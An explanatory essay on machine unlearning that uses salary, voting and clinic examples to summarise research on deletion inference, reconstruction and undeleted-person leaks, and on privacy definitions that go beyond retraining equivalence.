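Five employees let their firm publish their average salary. They earn 30, 34, 38, 42 and 61 thousand dollars a year, so the average is 41. The best-paid employee then withdraws, and the firm publishes the average of the other four, which is 36. Anyone who saw both figures can work out her salary:

5 × 41 − 4 × 36 = 61

Neither average reveals a salary by itself. The second average is exactly what the firm would have published if she had never taken part, so the firm has met the standard. If she had not withdrawn, her salary would have stayed private.

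Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* that trained models can leak in the same way. They gave an attacker two records from a model's training data, then deleted one at random and retrained from scratch. The attacker could query both the original and the retrained model, and had to identify the deleted record. A random guess would be right half the time. Their deletion inference attack measures how much the error on each record rose after retraining and picks the record with the larger rise. It works because a model usually fits its training examples better than other examples.

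On a dataset of about 500 house prices, the attack was right 99.8% of the time against linear regression and 80.4% against a small neural network. The weakest result was 54.2%, against a neural network that classified wines by grower. Gao and colleagues also deleted 100 pictures at a time from image classifiers trained on 15,000 or more, and the attack still picked out the deleted picture in most pairs.

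If the attacker counts only whether the model's answer is right or wrong, the expected rise in error on a deleted record is Feldman's memorization score for that record. The hospital's patient with the rare rash is therefore much easier to identify than the patient with the common one. In general, deletion most exposes the people whose records had the most effect on the model.

An attacker can sometimes recover the deleted record itself. Gao and colleagues attacked a model that labelled each handwritten character by finding the most similar one in its training data. They reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted characters by looking at which labels changed after a deletion. The same attack without a deletion produced nothing meaningful. They also recovered whole sentences from language models that predict each word from only the one or two before it. Word sequences that became less likely after the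 deletion must have appeared in the deleted sentence, so an attacker can chain them together to reconstruct it.

For a modern language model, the evidence is more modest. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested Phi-1.5, a small language model, on questions about fictitious authors. Exact unlearning, which matches retraining, leaked the most in this test. The extraction success rate was 0.5% with the new model alone, 7% with the old model alone and 12% with both. After gradient ascent, an approximate method, access to both models raised the rate only from 7% to 7.3%, because gradient ascent had damaged the new model so badly that comparing it with the old one was less useful.

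The attack needs two models that differ in little besides the deletion. A company that releases a large model once or twice a year will probably change much else between versions, and it may delete thousands of records at once. If the employee earning 42 had withdrawn at the same time as her colleague, an attacker could learn from the new average of 34 only that the two earned 103 between them. The risk is higher when a company publishes a model's weights, unlearns a few records and publishes the new weights, because anyone can then keep both copies.

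### When people withdraw because of what a model revealed

An attacker who never saw the original model may also learn about a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, call retraining equivalence unsound for this reason, and their example uses only addition. Imagine three club members who each vote −2, −1, 1 or 2 on a proposal, with negative numbers counting against it. Outsiders know that one member voted −2 and another 2, but not whether the third voted −1 or 1. The club publishes the total, and everyone on the winning side then withdraws their vote.

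| Third member's vote | First total | Votes withdrawn | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The club calculates the new total from the remaining vote alone, which is perfect retraining. But an outsider who knows how the members behave can still work out the third member's deleted vote from the new total, without having seen the first total.

Chourasia and Shah describe a more realistic version. A published model reveals that a certain person was in the training data, and many members of his group ask the company to delete their records. The next model represents that group poorly, which reveals his affiliation to anyone who knows why the others asked for deletion.

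Ginart and colleagues' exact definition doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people decide whether to withdraw without looking at the model. A 2021 definition extends the standard to requests that respond to earlier models. Chourasia and Shah prove that a procedure can satisfy even this definition with ε and δ both zero and still leak information about deleted records. In their construction, an attacker who designs the pattern of requests can use a single later release to identify a record deleted at the tenth step with at least 99.2% probability.

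Leaks can also build up slowly if a company keeps partial calculations to speed up later deletions, since these may preserve traces of deleted records. The definition limits how much each release reveals, but not the total over a long series. Suppose each new model includes an output that should be a fair coin flip, but the company's stored calculations tilt it to 52.5% heads if a deleted patient smoked and 47.5% if she didn't. With ε at 0.1, the definition allows any chance of heads between 45.2% and 54.8%. One release reveals almost nothing, but someone who saw 1,000 of them and went with the majority would correctly guess whether she smoked about 94% of the time.

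Chourasia and Shah also call the standard incomplete, because it rules out valid ways to delete data. A company that replaced its model with an untrained one would reveal nothing about anybody, but it would fail retraining equivalence because an untrained model is easy to tell from a retrained one. They admit that this example is useless in practice. A more practical example would be a hospital that scraps its model and buys one trained on other people's photographs. The hospital would also fail, even though the withdrawn photograph was not used to train the new model.

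Their alternative requires the new model to be close to something that cannot depend on the deleted record, whether or not that is a retrained model:

R_q(new model ‖ π(D₀′)) ≤ ε

D₀′ is the original data with another record in place of the deleted one, and π is any random procedure that turns D₀′ into a model. R_q is the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. A suitable π must exist for every deletion and every way requests can depend on earlier models. The company also must not keep hidden calculations that depend on the data.

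The untrained model passes, because π can return the same untrained model. The club fails because π receives the same input whether the third member's vote was −1 or 1, once another vote has replaced it. Its output therefore can't be close to both possible totals, 2 and −2.

Chourasia and Shah also prove that deleted records can't be safe under such requests unless the company protects the records it keeps. If a procedure meets their definition with a limit of ε_dd when requests ignore earlier models, and each model is differentially private with a limit of ε_dp, the procedure's limit rises to ε_dd + p·ε_dp when people can react to p earlier models. If ε_dd is 0.1 and ε_dp is 0.05, the limit is 0.2 after two models and 5.1 after 100.

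A company that releases few models is therefore less exposed to the slow leak in the coin example, which takes hundreds of releases. Infrequent releases don't prevent the leak in the club example, because it takes only one round of withdrawals. For a large model, though, there would have to be enough withdrawals to change its behaviour noticeably, and the outsider would need to know a good deal about who left and why.

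### When one person's withdrawal exposes another

The same five salaries show how deleting one person's data can harm someone who didn't ask for deletion. Suppose the firm publishes the median instead of the average, and takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of employees is even. The median of 30, 34, 38, 42 and 61 is 38. When the employee earning 61 withdraws, the median becomes 34, the exact salary of a colleague who is still in the data.

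*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. Trained models can leak information in the same way. The first theme park's cut-off of 105 cm, for instance, is the midpoint between two children's heights. Parents who know that their child is the shortest admitted, at 110 cm, can infer that the tallest child turned away is 100 cm. If they then withdraw their child's record and the cut-off moves to 106 cm, they can also infer that the next-shortest admitted child is 112 cm.

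One could object that a median reveals somebody's exact salary even before any deletion, so the firm should never have published it. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a task that is safe to perform once. Their theorem states that such a task exists with two properties:

1. A differentially private algorithm can solve it accurately, with ε and δ that shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.
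2. If the algorithm gives an accurate answer for the remaining data after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost all of the dataset by deleting them one at a time.

"A few" means a number that grows with the dataset but may grow as slowly as one likes.

In the task, the number of dummy records determines which question the data's holder answers. In a small version without noise, a clinic has four patients, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, and an attacker has added three dummy records.

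| Dummy records left | Question the clinic answers | Answer | Who could have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | How many of the four patients have the condition? | 1 | Any one of the four |
| 2 | How many of Ana and Cal have it? | 1 | Ana or Cal |
| 1 | How many of Ben and Cal have it? | 1 | Cal |

After two deletions, the attacker knows that Cal has the condition and the others don't. No patient withdrew, and every answer was correct for the data that remained.

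In the full construction, the holder answers a batch of questions each time, adding noise to the answers. One batch reveals little, but there are as many questions as possible records, and an earlier result shows that approximate answers to all of them are enough to rebuild almost the whole dataset. Preventing this would take errors proportional to the square root of the number of possible records, so on the order of 1,000 for a million possible records.

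Cohen and colleagues designed the task to make the attack work, and the attacker must see every release. They also allow a larger δ than is usual in differential privacy. With a stricter δ, the attacker needs more records, and their number must grow faster than log(1/δ)/ε². For a δ of one in a million, this expression is about 14 when ε is 1 and about 1,400 when ε is 0.1. The theorem applies to any algorithm that keeps its answers accurate as people leave, whether or not it retrains. It shows that the standard of retraining equivalence permits such leaks.

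Cohen and colleagues also ran an attack on k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts data points into groups and reports each group's centre. An attacker deletes one of their own points, which shifts a centre and can move someone else's point to another group. If a group of five with its centre at 10 becomes a group of four with its centre at 9, the point that left was 5 × 10 − 4 × 9 = 14. The attacker can often work out the group sizes from the centres. In simulations, this exposed other people's points several times.

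This result matters least of the three for large models that are released rarely. If each release answered 1% of the questions, the attacker would need 100 releases, or 25 years at four a year. Nobody has shown that training a language model resembles the special task. The risk is more immediate for services that recalculate simple statistics or clusters whenever someone leaves.

### Definitions that protect the people who stay

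Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that they call "undeleted-safe". Let A(D) be the first release and A(D, y₁, …, y_k) the release after the deletion of records y₁ to y_k. An algorithm is undeleted-safe if some simulator, a program without access to the remaining data, can satisfy:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

Under this definition, anyone who has the first release and the deleted records must be able to produce all the later releases, so those releases reveal nothing new about the people who stayed. Releasing the average salary meets this requirement, because someone who knows that five people averaged 41 and that the one who left earned 61 can calculate the new average of 36. Releasing the median does not, because the new median of 34 can't be calculated from the old median of 38 and the deleted salary of 61. Stricter versions let the attacker choose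 which records to delete in response to earlier releases.

The definition deliberately doesn't protect the person who withdraws or limit what the first release reveals. Earlier definitions that do protect that person can be very restrictive. Gao and colleagues' definition would let outsiders notice that a record was deleted but not which one, and Chourasia and Shah's limits what requests can reveal. Cohen and colleagues point out that both forbid exact totals and a public noticeboard where people can post messages and later remove them.

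However, an algorithm can be undeleted-safe without deleting anything. A company that published the median once and ignored every later deletion request would meet the definition, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of approximate medians. The definition therefore needs a separate requirement that the company update its answers.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues combine the two. A retroactive algorithm lets people change past entries and then answers as if the revised history had always been the real one. They require that if two histories have the same surviving data from some point on, the answers from that point on have the same distribution. For example, one register might gain a name and later lose it, while another never had it. Once the name is gone, nobody should be able to use later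 answers to tell the registers apart.

Their other requirement is differential privacy for the whole series of releases, so that adding or removing any single update barely changes what an observer sees. Joining and later withdrawing counts as two updates, so a person who does both gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The firm would have to add enough noise that comparing the two averages no longer reveals the employee's salary.

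An algorithm can achieve retroactivity alone without error by recalculating from the current data. Privacy always reduces accuracy, so Kaplan and colleagues ask whether requiring retroactivity as well adds more error. For totals, histograms and some kinds of clustering, it adds essentially none. It does add error when counting the distinct items in a changing dataset. When items rarely come and go, a private algorithm can add less noise, but this requires a record of past activity that includes deleted items. A retroactive algorithm must erase deleted items from its records, so its error grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds, even if nobody deletes anything. Their examples cover only statistics and clustering, so the added error for a large neural network remains unknown.

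### What the standard was meant to do

Defenders of retraining equivalence can reply that it was meant to undo a record's influence, and that limiting what a model reveals is a separate job. In the salary example, the second average doesn't depend on the employee who left. The leak requires the first average, which the firm published while it still had her permission, and it can't make people forget that figure. Chourasia and Shah accept part of this argument. Their analysis excludes comparisons of models from before and after a deletion, because the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

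This reply is fairly convincing when the person at risk is the one who withdraws, because a company could warn her that withdrawing may reveal her record and let her decide. It is much less convincing for the colleague earning 34, who had no say in the withdrawal.

But adding a record can cause the colleague's problem too. If the firm had started with four employees and then hired the one earning 61, the median would have risen from 34 to 38 and revealed the same two salaries. Gao and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt their methods to models that gain records. Any company that keeps publishing accurate results from slightly different data faces this risk, and a better definition of deletion would address only part of it.

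Deletion gives an attacker unusual control, because a company that must honour requests has to change its data whenever the attacker asks. The company can limit that control by processing requests in batches on a fixed schedule, so that no single request triggers a new release. This works against an attacker with a few records if enough other people withdraw in the same period. However, withdrawn records stay in the model for longer.
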